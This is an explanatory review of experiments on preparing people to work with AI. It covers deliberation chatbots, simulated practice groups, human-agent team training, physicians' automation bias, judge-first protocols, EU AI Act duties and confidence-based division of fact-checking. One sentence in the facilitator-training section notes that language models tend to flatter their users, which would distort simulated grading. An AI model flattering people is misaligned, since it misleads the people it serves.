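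The human raters and the model were more than one point apart on about half of the messages. This gap is several times the size of the effect, but random errors mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of messages. A consistent bias in the model's scores toward the chatbot's style would not cancel out. Detecting such a bias would require comparing the three conditions on human scores alone, and 36 messages per condition are far too few for that. The effect is probably real, though its size is less certain, because human and model scores broadly agree on which messages are well justified, and the chatbot most clearly beat the written exercise on that dimension.

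### Preparation or more discussion?

Seven minutes is a large share of a short session, so an organiser also has to consider how else the group could use the time. Li and colleagues compared the chatbot with an unrelated video and a written exercise, but not with seven more minutes of discussion.

Their surveys suggest this comparison might be close. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported a better understanding of the other side's reasons than people in either of the other conditions. After ten minutes of discussion, most such differences had disappeared. Around 30% of the chatbot's users also changed their rating of the policy before the discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then changed their ratings more during the discussion, and by the end the average change was about the same in all conditions. The direction of change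 did not differ either, which is some reassurance that the chatbot was not steering people.

Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot gives people in advance some of what they would otherwise get from the discussion. If so, preparation may add little for a group that has an hour to talk. It should help most when the discussion is short, or when people can prepare at home but have limited time together.

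Another practical difficulty is that some members of a real assembly would skip the preparation, and they might be the people who needed it most. Li and colleagues hope that a few well-prepared members would raise the standard for the rest, but their experiment didn't test this because everyone in a group had the same preparation.

### Letting facilitators practise on simulated groups

Facilitators need preparation too. They learn mainly by facilitating, but it is hard to find groups of citizens for them to practise with. A language model could simulate such a group by inventing participants with different backgrounds and writing their discussion live, and a trainee could interrupt at any point. The simulated participants would respond, ignore the trainee or misunderstand, as real ones do.

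In this kind of practice, unlike in a real session, a trainee who handled a quarrel badly could return to the moment before it started and try something else. Several trainees could also start from the same point, so an instructor could compare how their sessions turned out. Afterwards, the simulated members could fill in a survey on how fair the trainee had been, quoting the remarks they objected to, and an experienced facilitator could review the session with the trainee. The National Academies committee similarly notes that simulations for human-AI teams let trainees experience events that would rarely occur in real work. For a facilitator, such an event might be a member walking out halfway through.

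So far this is a proposal, and the simulated groups may not be realistic enough. Simulated conversation has fewer interruptions and unfinished sentences than real talk. Flechtner's AI groups also disagreed differently from human assemblies, so a trainee could learn to handle a pattern of disagreement that real groups seldom show. Language models also tend to flatter their users, which is a problem if the simulated members grade the trainee. A fair test would assign novice facilitators at random to practise on simulated groups or on each other, and then have real participants rate them.

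### Preparing people to work with an AI agent

People can prepare to work with an AI teammate by reading about it, trying it out, or following an instructor's guidance on when to use it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two methods. Sixty people, nearly all regular video game players, each flew a simulated aircraft alongside a second one flown by an AI agent. The pair had four minutes to find targets on a map, work out which were hostile and identify their weapons. To identify a weapon, one of the aircraft had to fly within its range and risk being hit. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to send the agent.

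Twenty participants read a six-page description of how the agent chose its path, what it was good and bad at, and how it made decisions. Another twenty had a practice round with the agent. The rest learned only which commands they could give. Everyone then played four rounds.

Both kinds of preparation led people to the sensible strategy sooner. In the first two rounds, prepared participants were more likely to send the agent after weapons. By the last two rounds, unprepared participants were starting to do the same. But average scores were almost the same: 1,287 for those who had read the description, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for those who had done neither. The prepared groups did slightly better on a three-question quiz about what the agent would do, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

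Reading and practice also produced different habits. Readers tended to give all the dangerous work to the agent. This reliably earned them about 1,300 points, but they missed the bonus for finishing early, which required taking some of the risk themselves. Several said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, and most participants found the agent's decision formulas too complicated to help. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent run on its own, since they had already seen what it did, but they understood less about how it worked and reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues reasonably recommend combining a description with guided practice and free experimentation, but they did not test the combination.

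Among participants who had read the description or practised, those with experience in AI scored lower on the quiz than those without it, averaging 1.45 compared with 2.11 out of 3. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the experienced participants had expectations about how such an agent behaves, and that this agent did not always meet them. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence, but it may be a mistake to let experienced AI users skip the briefing.

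### Guided practice and the use of the agent

People who can practise freely may never try the AI. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a virtual-reality game about building railway lines for a growing city. Players could do everything by hand or tell an AI agent to do it. Four volunteers explored the game as they liked. Another four first had a guided session in which an experimenter told them when to ask the agent for help and with what. In a second session, they had to give the agent their next action every 30 seconds.

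In the test rounds that followed, all four guided players used the agent, about once for every twelve actions of their own. Only one of the four self-taught players used it. In a second pilot, five more people received the guided practice, and all of them used the agent. But guidance didn't improve performance, measured by passengers delivered, in either pilot. Wu and colleagues suggest that the self-taught players may have learned more about designing railway networks because they weren't busy learning to give orders to an agent.

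The follow-up, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It again compared guided with self-paced practice, this time in an unfamiliar logistics task. Guided participants worked with the agent more robustly and tended to score higher. Calling on the agent helped most in the periods when the stakes were highest. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, training should teach people to recognise those periods rather than to use the agent at regular intervals.

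In the pilots, Wu and colleagues measured teamwork by how many actions people gave to the agent compared with how many they took themselves. This score rises whenever people use the agent more, so someone who hands everything to a faulty agent would score very well. Getting people to use an AI is different from getting them to reject its mistakes, which is what AI literacy courses for physicians try to do.

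### Teaching a team through the agent's behaviour

An older experiment produced a clearer gain in performance without giving participants a lesson. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, had thirty teams fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. Each team had two participants and a pilot. The participants believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a member of the research staff following a script in another room. During the missions, equipment broke down and the supposed AI made mistakes.

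Some teams had a training mission in which the AI pilot gave and requested information earlier than usual, though nobody told them why. The human members picked up the habit and kept giving each other information before being asked. These teams photographed their targets faster and recovered from more of the pilot's mistakes. In other teams, the training mission lowered people's expectations of the pilot and encouraged them to keep working with it when it failed. Their trust held up better over the later missions, but they performed no better than teams with ordinary training.

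Trust and performance are separate here, although discussions of human-AI teams often treat them as one goal. People who know an AI's limits may lose less trust in it when it fails, but still not know how to respond. The teams with the more forthcoming pilot had practised something they could use when things went wrong.

The experiment predates today's language models, and a person with a script can be more consistent than a real agent, but the method would be easy to adapt. In a discussion about closing a main street, an AI facilitator could volunteer relevant facts early in a practice round and ask members for theirs. Researchers could then see whether the members kept sharing information after the AI stopped contributing. However, people might learn an AI's bad habits just as readily. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that communicated poorly led its human teammates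 to share less.

### Preparation at work

The study closest to ordinary office life had mixed results. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. They first worked in pairs to write a plan for using AI in their department, and then each wrote a reply alone to colleagues' concerns about AI. For the first task, half of the pairs had to follow a protocol in which they met by video, talked the plan through, and had Copilot draft it from the transcript. The other half worked however they liked.

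Pairs assigned to the protocol were much less likely to produce a document, and the documents they did produce were worse on average. But most of them did not follow the protocol. Of the 165 people whose behaviour Farach and colleagues could classify, 77 were unable to meet their partner at the same time, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and only 37 did what the protocol required. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether talking first and letting an AI draft is a good idea. It does show how a protocol that depends on everyone connecting at once can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a well-designed protocol will remove the need for training.

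Before the second task, the same half learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" that, like a bright intern, needs context and feedback, and practised refining its answers over several turns. The others learned its features and how to write a prompt. The best documents from the "thought partner" group were better than the best from the other group. Farach and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result. One condition ran in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the time of day could account for some of the difference. The analysis included only 210 individual documents, and the AI model that graded them was sensitive to their length.

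Researchers are trying to define more precisely what a course should teach. Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues distinguish teamwork skills, such as communicating, coordinating and adapting, from self-regulation, which includes keeping one's trust in the AI at the right level. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, investigates whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills they need to work with an agent.

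### How far the games carry over

Of these experiments, only the one by Li and colleagues measured a group discussion of a public question, and the AI had left before that discussion began. The rest used aircraft games, railway games, drone missions and office documents. None of the experiments prepared people for mixed deliberation, in which an AI would argue back.

Games differ from deliberation in ways that matter for training. The agents in the aircraft and railway games carried out commands, and players could see from the score whether a strategy worked. An AI member of a group offers opinions, and the group has no score to show when it has accepted a bad one. The aircraft agent also followed fixed rules, so a six-page description of it stayed accurate for the whole experiment. A description of a language model may be out of date after the next update, and the model's behaviour also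 depends on how people talk to it.

Some lessons should still carry over. Participants in the aircraft game valued knowing what the agent was good at because it helped them decide how to divide the work. The five people discussing their main street could use the same kind of information, such as that the AI can summarise a traffic survey well but doesn't know how deliveries to the Owl's shop work. Details of how the AI works internally will probably help them as little as the decision formulas helped the players.

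The early advantage from preparation may matter more when citizens meet once for a ten-minute discussion than it did in the game, where unprepared players caught up after two rounds. But the prepared players did not score higher even though they found a good strategy sooner, so a faster start may not lead to a better discussion.

### A trial that could settle it

A useful trial would test people in the situation they are preparing for. Groups of three would discuss a question with an AI member that is right about most facts and wrong about some. Unlike the groups in Li and colleagues' experiment, they would then have to reach a joint decision. Half the groups would first spend seven minutes with the questioning chatbot, and the other half would get seven more minutes of discussion. Within each half, some groups would have a practice round with an AI member that makes mistakes, and the others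 would spend the same time reading a one-page description of that AI member.

Facts and values would need separate measures. Researchers could measure how well people tell the AI's right factual claims from its wrong ones. Human raters who don't know which preparation a group had could score the discussion of values. Including some groups in which only one member had prepared would show whether the benefit spreads to the other members.

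Such a trial is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.3, researchers need about 175 groups on each side of a comparison. Because every group counts towards both comparisons, the main design needs about 350 groups, or 1,050 people, fewer than Li and colleagues recruited. But the chatbot's advantage over more discussion will probably be smaller than its advantage over an unrelated video. If the advantage over more discussion is *d* = 0.2, the trial needs about 785 groups, or some 2,350 people.

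Bringing the participants back a few weeks later for a discussion with no AI and no preparation would cost more, but it would show whether the people who had used the chatbot had learned to argue better, which a single session cannot show. If they had lost their advantage, organisers would have to provide the chatbot every time.

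## Can people be trained not to follow wrong AI advice?

A course might teach people to spot wrong advice, or it might only make them warier of all advice. Few researchers have compared trained people with untrained ones, so nobody knows which effect most courses have. Researchers have run better tests of changes to the protocol. In one experiment, people who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice copied far fewer of its mistakes than others did, and they did about as well as the others when the advice was good.

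Wariness alone can lead people to reject correct advice. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the advice was right in about two thirds of the cases where participants overrode it.

### Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources, or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

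Other physicians, who didn't know which advice each participant had received, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

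The physicians did not always follow the flawed advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. It is unclear how much the training contributed to that result, because the trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The training helped if untrained physicians would have got, say, 40% of those cases right, but not if they would also have got 62%. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* does not provide this comparison either, because all 60 of its physicians had AI training.

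The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes the 14 points hard to interpret. Suppose a physician would get a case right 75% of the time alone, 90% of the time with sound advice and 62% of the time with wrong advice. The gap between sound and wrong advice is 28 points, but only 13 of those points are harm from the wrong advice. The other 15 are the benefit of sound advice, which the physician missed. Even someone who uses advice sensibly will do worse when the advice gets worse.

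### Is the problem specific to AI?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports them, in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. To show that the physicians in Pakistan were deferring to a machine in particular, the trial would have needed a group that received the same errors from a colleague.

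If people take wrong advice from an AI much as they take it from a consultant, practice in checking any confident recommendation against the evidence may help more than lessons on how language models work. The similarity would not make the problem smaller, because one AI system can give the same wrong answer to thousands of physicians, far more than a mistaken colleague is likely to mislead.

### What AI courses have changed

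*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a course in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants scored higher than a control group on a ten-item AI literacy scale (55.2 vs. 51.4), with the largest gain on understanding data. But the two groups scored almost the same on the item about recognising persuasion by AI (5.53 vs. 5.42), so people can evidently learn how a model works without becoming more confident that they would notice it persuading them.

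Results from schools are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint that found no reduction in over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations after a short lesson. Both findings can be true, since a student may learn to ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer. Whether people accept wrong answers matters more for deliberation, and a literacy test does not measure this.

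### Does knowing the subject help?

Knowledge of the subject protects people to some extent. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which predates the use of language models in clinics. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

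| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped readers a lot when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but made almost no difference when it was right. But even very experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases with wrong suggestions right, so years of practice did not fully protect them. The experiment exaggerates the everyday risk, because a system in clinical use would make far fewer errors and real patients would depend on the reading.

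More recent studies mostly agree. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. When they saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 76%. When the AI gave its reasoning in writing, tutors had no detectable advantage over crowd workers. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians still in medical training got none of the cases right when the AI was wrong, while fully trained clinicians got two thirds right. These figures come from about ten decisions, so their exact values mean little.

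Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger study by Orson Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained itself in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady despite wrong advice. This contrasts with the trial in Pakistan, perhaps because the tasks differed. A doctor can check a claim about a rash by looking at the picture, but has to work through a complicated written case again to check its diagnosis.

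A short course can't supply this kind of knowledge. The five people deciding about their main street know things about it that the AI doesn't, but they won't learn traffic engineering before the meeting. Any help in resisting a wrong traffic forecast probably has to come from the protocol.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one such change on 72 AI-trained physicians. According to its ClinicalTrialsFinder entry, the trial required at least ten hours of training with hands-on practice. The physicians again diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

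Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also received a two-part nudge. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, shown so that they would start with realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. The idea is that people can't scrutinise everything equally, so a warning should direct their attention to the recommendations that need it.

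Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All the physicians had been trained, so this is good evidence that training left room for improvement. It is weaker evidence that the nudge made them pay more attention, because the traffic light also gave them new information, a second opinion from three other models. They may have followed the light instead of looking harder at the case, which would shift their over-reliance from one AI to several.

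The light may also work less well on mistakes that an AI makes by itself. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, and then the light would be green.

The score combines good and bad recommendations, so it does not show how much good advice the nudge led physicians to reject. Any loss from rejecting good advice must have been smaller than the gain from rejecting bad advice, at least when half of the cases contained errors. If only one case in 20 contained an error, good advice would count for much more, and the loss could exceed the gain.

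### Judging before seeing the advice

An easier step is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In theory, this gives them something to compare the advice with, and they look at the evidence before the AI can influence what they notice. But committing to an answer could also make people defend it against good advice.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. In one, a student rarely spoke up in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement. The panel of experts who set the answers considered silence alone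 too little evidence.

One group answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. A second group saw the advice before answering, and were then asked to reread the scenario and revise their answers if they wished. A third group worked without AI. Half of the advice was misleading, and participants didn't know which half.

| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice: chose the experts' plan and reason | 65.2% | 66.2% |
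| Misleading advice: chose the experts' plan and reason | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied it in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

People who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice were much better at telling good advice from bad. They adopted good advice 39 points more often than misleading advice, compared with 19 points for people who saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, the accuracy of those who judged first did not differ significantly from that of people working without AI, while those who saw the advice first were less accurate than people without AI. When the advice was good, both groups were more accurate than people without AI.

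Judging first appears to lose one point when the AI is right, because people reject some good advice, but the experiment measured this loss imprecisely. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a small gain. The size of the loss matters because real AI advice is usually right much more often than half the time. Judging first gains 16.2 points on each wrong case and loses 1.0 on each right one, so it helps overall if the AI is wrong in more than about 6% of cases. If the true loss were 12 points, the AI would have to be wrong in more than 40% of cases.

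Yan says the order may not explain the whole effect. People who judged first also had to produce their own answer and commit to it, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these steps from the effect of order. This hardly matters for an organiser, since the protocol would include all three. The more serious limitations are that Yan set the analysis plan without registering it publicly and that the trainees came from one university.

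Columbia DBMI also reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, and that physicians deferred particularly strongly when an explanation came with it. But answering independently first only partly protects people from wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had already chosen an answer switched to the AI's suggestion in 48% of cases when it was right and in 34% when it was wrong.

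### Showing advice only when people need it

If early advice does harm, the AI could give advice only when someone asks for it or when its answer differs from theirs. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases.

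In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs in half of the trials and could request it in the other half. They requested it about a quarter of the time, and their overall accuracy did not change. People asked when they were unsure, and then tended to follow whatever verdict they got. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed help they needed. Enríquez and colleagues proposed optional AI help as a safeguard for public deliberation. These results suggest it will do little to reduce over-reliance, because the people who ask are often those least able to judge the answer.

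In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked mainly when they doubted the verdict. When the AI was right, those who asked did worse than those who did not, so the extra information led them to reject correct advice.

In the last experiment, 86 people decided alone first, and the AI's verdict appeared only if it contradicted them. They could then change their minds. Per 100 decisions, they made these errors:

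| | Advice beside the photographs | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Accepted wrong advice after seeing it | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9 |
| Total errors | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Here, people who judged first rejected good advice less often, although one might fear that judging first would make them stubborn. When the AI contradicted them, they switched in about 59% of the cases where it was right and only 16% of those where it was wrong. But the protocol doesn't flag cases where a person and the AI make the same mistake, so nobody looks at them again. With these cases included, people's final answers contained 2.8 wrong AI verdicts per 100, compared with 2.1 when they saw the advice from the start. The overall difference in accuracy between the two arrangements was not statistically significant.

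Radiology has a similar problem when the AI fails to flag something. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers. Without AI, they caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. With its prompts on screen, they caught 39%. A warning on the AI's recommendations cannot help with a cancer the AI did not flag, but a reader who records a view of the scan before seeing the AI's output might still catch it.

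A group can partly guard against shared mistakes in a way that a single person can't. If the five people on the main street each write down an estimate of the extra traffic before the AI gives one, their estimates may differ even when the AI agrees with one of them, and the facilitator can ask why. This works only if the five don't all share the same mistaken assumption.

### What European law asks for

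The EU's AI Act addresses both training and design, but it relies on training more than these experiments justify. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use them. High-risk systems are those with serious consequences for safety or rights, such as some used in hiring, education or the courts.

| | Who has the duty | What it asks |
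|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of staff and others who use AI on their behalf |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

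Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this requirement. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have only had to support the development of AI literacy. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

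The same regulation postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards for compliance are also late. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the rest as still in development.

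The evidence gives some support for Article 26. People who know the subject resist wrong advice better, so it makes sense to choose overseers for their competence. There is less support for relying on awareness. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had learned to evaluate AI output critically. Awareness may also do little against the strong form of automation bias, in which people defer despite having seen the contrary evidence. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they are not always.

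Article 14 could still do more than raise awareness, because it is a rule about design. A provider could meet it partly by building a system that collects the overseer's judgement before showing its output. The article already requires two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. It does not require them to make a judgement before seeing the match.

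These duties probably won't help the participants in a citizens' assembly. Article 4 covers the town's staff and others who use AI on the town's behalf, and residents who come to deliberate are probably neither. An organiser who wants to protect them will have to do so through the assembly's protocol.

### Separating the course from the protocol

To find out what training adds, a trial has to vary the training and the protocol independently. Researchers would assign people at random to four groups:

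| | Sees the advice first | Judges first |
|---|---|---|
| **Course on an unrelated subject** | Neither help | Protocol only |
| **AI literacy course of the same length** | Course only | Both |

A fifth group would work without AI, so that researchers could separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of good advice. Everyone would judge the same 24 cases, and the AI advice would be wrong in six of them. The errors should be ones the AI really made, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot. Researchers would report the share of right advice people followed and the share of wrong advice they rejected. A hospital or a town could use both figures to work out the net effect for an AI with the same error rate as its own.

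Based on the spread of scores in Yan's experiment, a trial with about 270 people across the four AI groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect of either the course or the protocol on the wrong-advice cases. Finding out whether the course still helps people who already judge first would take about 1,100 people, enough to detect an 8-point difference between the course's effects under the two protocols. Ruling out a loss of more than 3 points on good advice would take up to about 1,400, which is far more than the physician trials recruited but feasible with students or online participants.

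None of the experiments above let people discuss the advice, so the trial should add a second stage. After answering alone, participants would meet in groups of three from the same condition and decide together. This would show whether a member who has caught an error can convince the other two or gives in when they both agree with the AI. Because group members influence each other, the analysis of this stage would need to treat each group, rather than each person, as one observation.

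If the course helps only people who see the advice before answering, organisers can skip the 20 hours of training and have everyone write down an answer before seeing the advice. If it also helps people who answer first, organisers will have to decide whether catching the extra mistakes is worth the time.

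## When does human judgement improve on the AI's own answer?

Even people who resist wrong advice may add nothing to a decision, because the AI alone might have done as well or better. Researchers who compared people using AI with people alone and with AI alone usually found that people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. One arrangement that has done better is to send people only the cases on which the AI is weak.

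### Complementarity in 1,000 cases

People and AI together do better than either does alone, which is called complementarity, only if people are right on some cases where the AI is wrong and the procedure identifies those cases. Even a person who knows the answer to every question the AI gets wrong can't help if nobody can tell which questions those are.

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 factual claims residents have made about closing their main street. It is confident about 800 of them and right on 95% of those. On the other 200, the AI is right 60% of the time and people are right 70%.

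| | Right on the 800 confident cases | Right on the 200 doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 760 | 120 | 880 (88%) |
| People decide the doubtful cases | 760 | 140 | 900 (90%) |
| People copy the AI on the doubtful cases | 760 | 120 | 880 (88%) |

If people checked all 1,000 claims and were right on 80% of the 800, they would get only 780 right. They still improve the result by deciding the doubtful cases. The gain disappears if they copy the AI's answers on all of those cases, and halves if they copy them on half.

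The gain of 20 is also a net figure. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they correct 56 of its 80 errors on the doubtful cases but replace 36 of its 120 right answers with wrong ones. A procedure that kept the corrections without adding new errors would get 936 claims right. Of the 100 errors left after human review, 40 are on claims where the AI was confident, which nobody checks.

### How Google DeepMind divided the work

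Jain and colleagues tested this arrangement on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users. Their AI fact-checker, a tuned version of the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict.

Jain and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and discarding the badly formatted results, which left about 33 on average. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the score was 61%. They accepted the AI's verdict when the score was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to online workers with no special training in fact-checking. Several workers rated each sentence.

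| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Both requirements were met. The confidence score was a fairly good guide to the AI's accuracy, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were hard for the AI. When the sentences weren't divided between people and the AI, people who had the AI's help on every sentence still did worse than the AI alone.

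The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. At the raters' average speed, the 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours of work, or two hours per additional correct verdict. That time may be well spent on checking medical claims but not on checking trivia. The gain might also be slightly smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the finding doesn't depend on that exact threshold.

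The further gain to 91.3% is harder to interpret because some of the people who saw the AI's evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the unassisted raters came from the first round. When Jain and colleagues later tested practised raters without assistance, the combination reached 90.3%, so practice might explain half of the gain or more.

### What the raters saw

Jain and colleagues also compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance. The next table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the doubtful sentences, so the figures are lower than those for majority votes.

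| What raters saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

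The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues counted over-reliance only when assistance made raters less accurate than unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong. This is stricter than counting every wrong verdict a rater shares with the AI, since some raters would have made the same mistake without assistance. By this measure, raters over-relied when they saw the AI's verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence. Seeing the verdict alone had no clear harmful effect.

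Raters under-relied on the AI with every form of assistance, never accepting all of its correct verdicts. Under-reliance was worst with search results alone and with the two opposing arguments, which raters may have ignored.

The quotations were the only aid that helped raters when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. This may be because a fact-checker can find a useful passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a rater who sees only the passage can do better. The confidence score worked well for deciding who should judge a sentence, but showing it to the person judging did not work well.

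Carelessness does not seem to explain the over-reliance. The interface warned raters several times that the AI might mislead them. In another test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time. Unassisted raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much.

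By the last round, even the quotations no longer helped practised raters. The accuracy of unassisted individuals on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

### When agreement looks like evidence

The car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how the second requirement can fail. Buyers who saw separate verdicts for the photographs and the technical details did better only because they followed the AI more often.

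The likely reason is that buyers acted as if agreement between the two separate verdicts showed whether to trust the overall advice. It didn't, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree, buyers don't see them | 70.8% | 37.5% |
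| Verdicts agree, buyers see them | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree, buyers don't see them | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts disagree, buyers see them | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Buyers took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation and made no use of disagreement. The verdicts came from separate requests to the same model, GPT-5.1, so they could share its mistakes, and their agreement was only weak confirmation.

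The DeepMind fact-checker's confidence score also measured how far one model agreed with itself, and it was useful there, but Jain and colleagues could compare the score with known answers. Buyers had no such answers, and nobody told them after each car whether they had been right. In a real system, disagreement between the photographs and the technical details may well predict errors, and an interface could then show people how often it does. The figures for wrong advice rest on only eight cars with agreeing verdicts and eight with disagreeing ones, so their exact size is uncertain.

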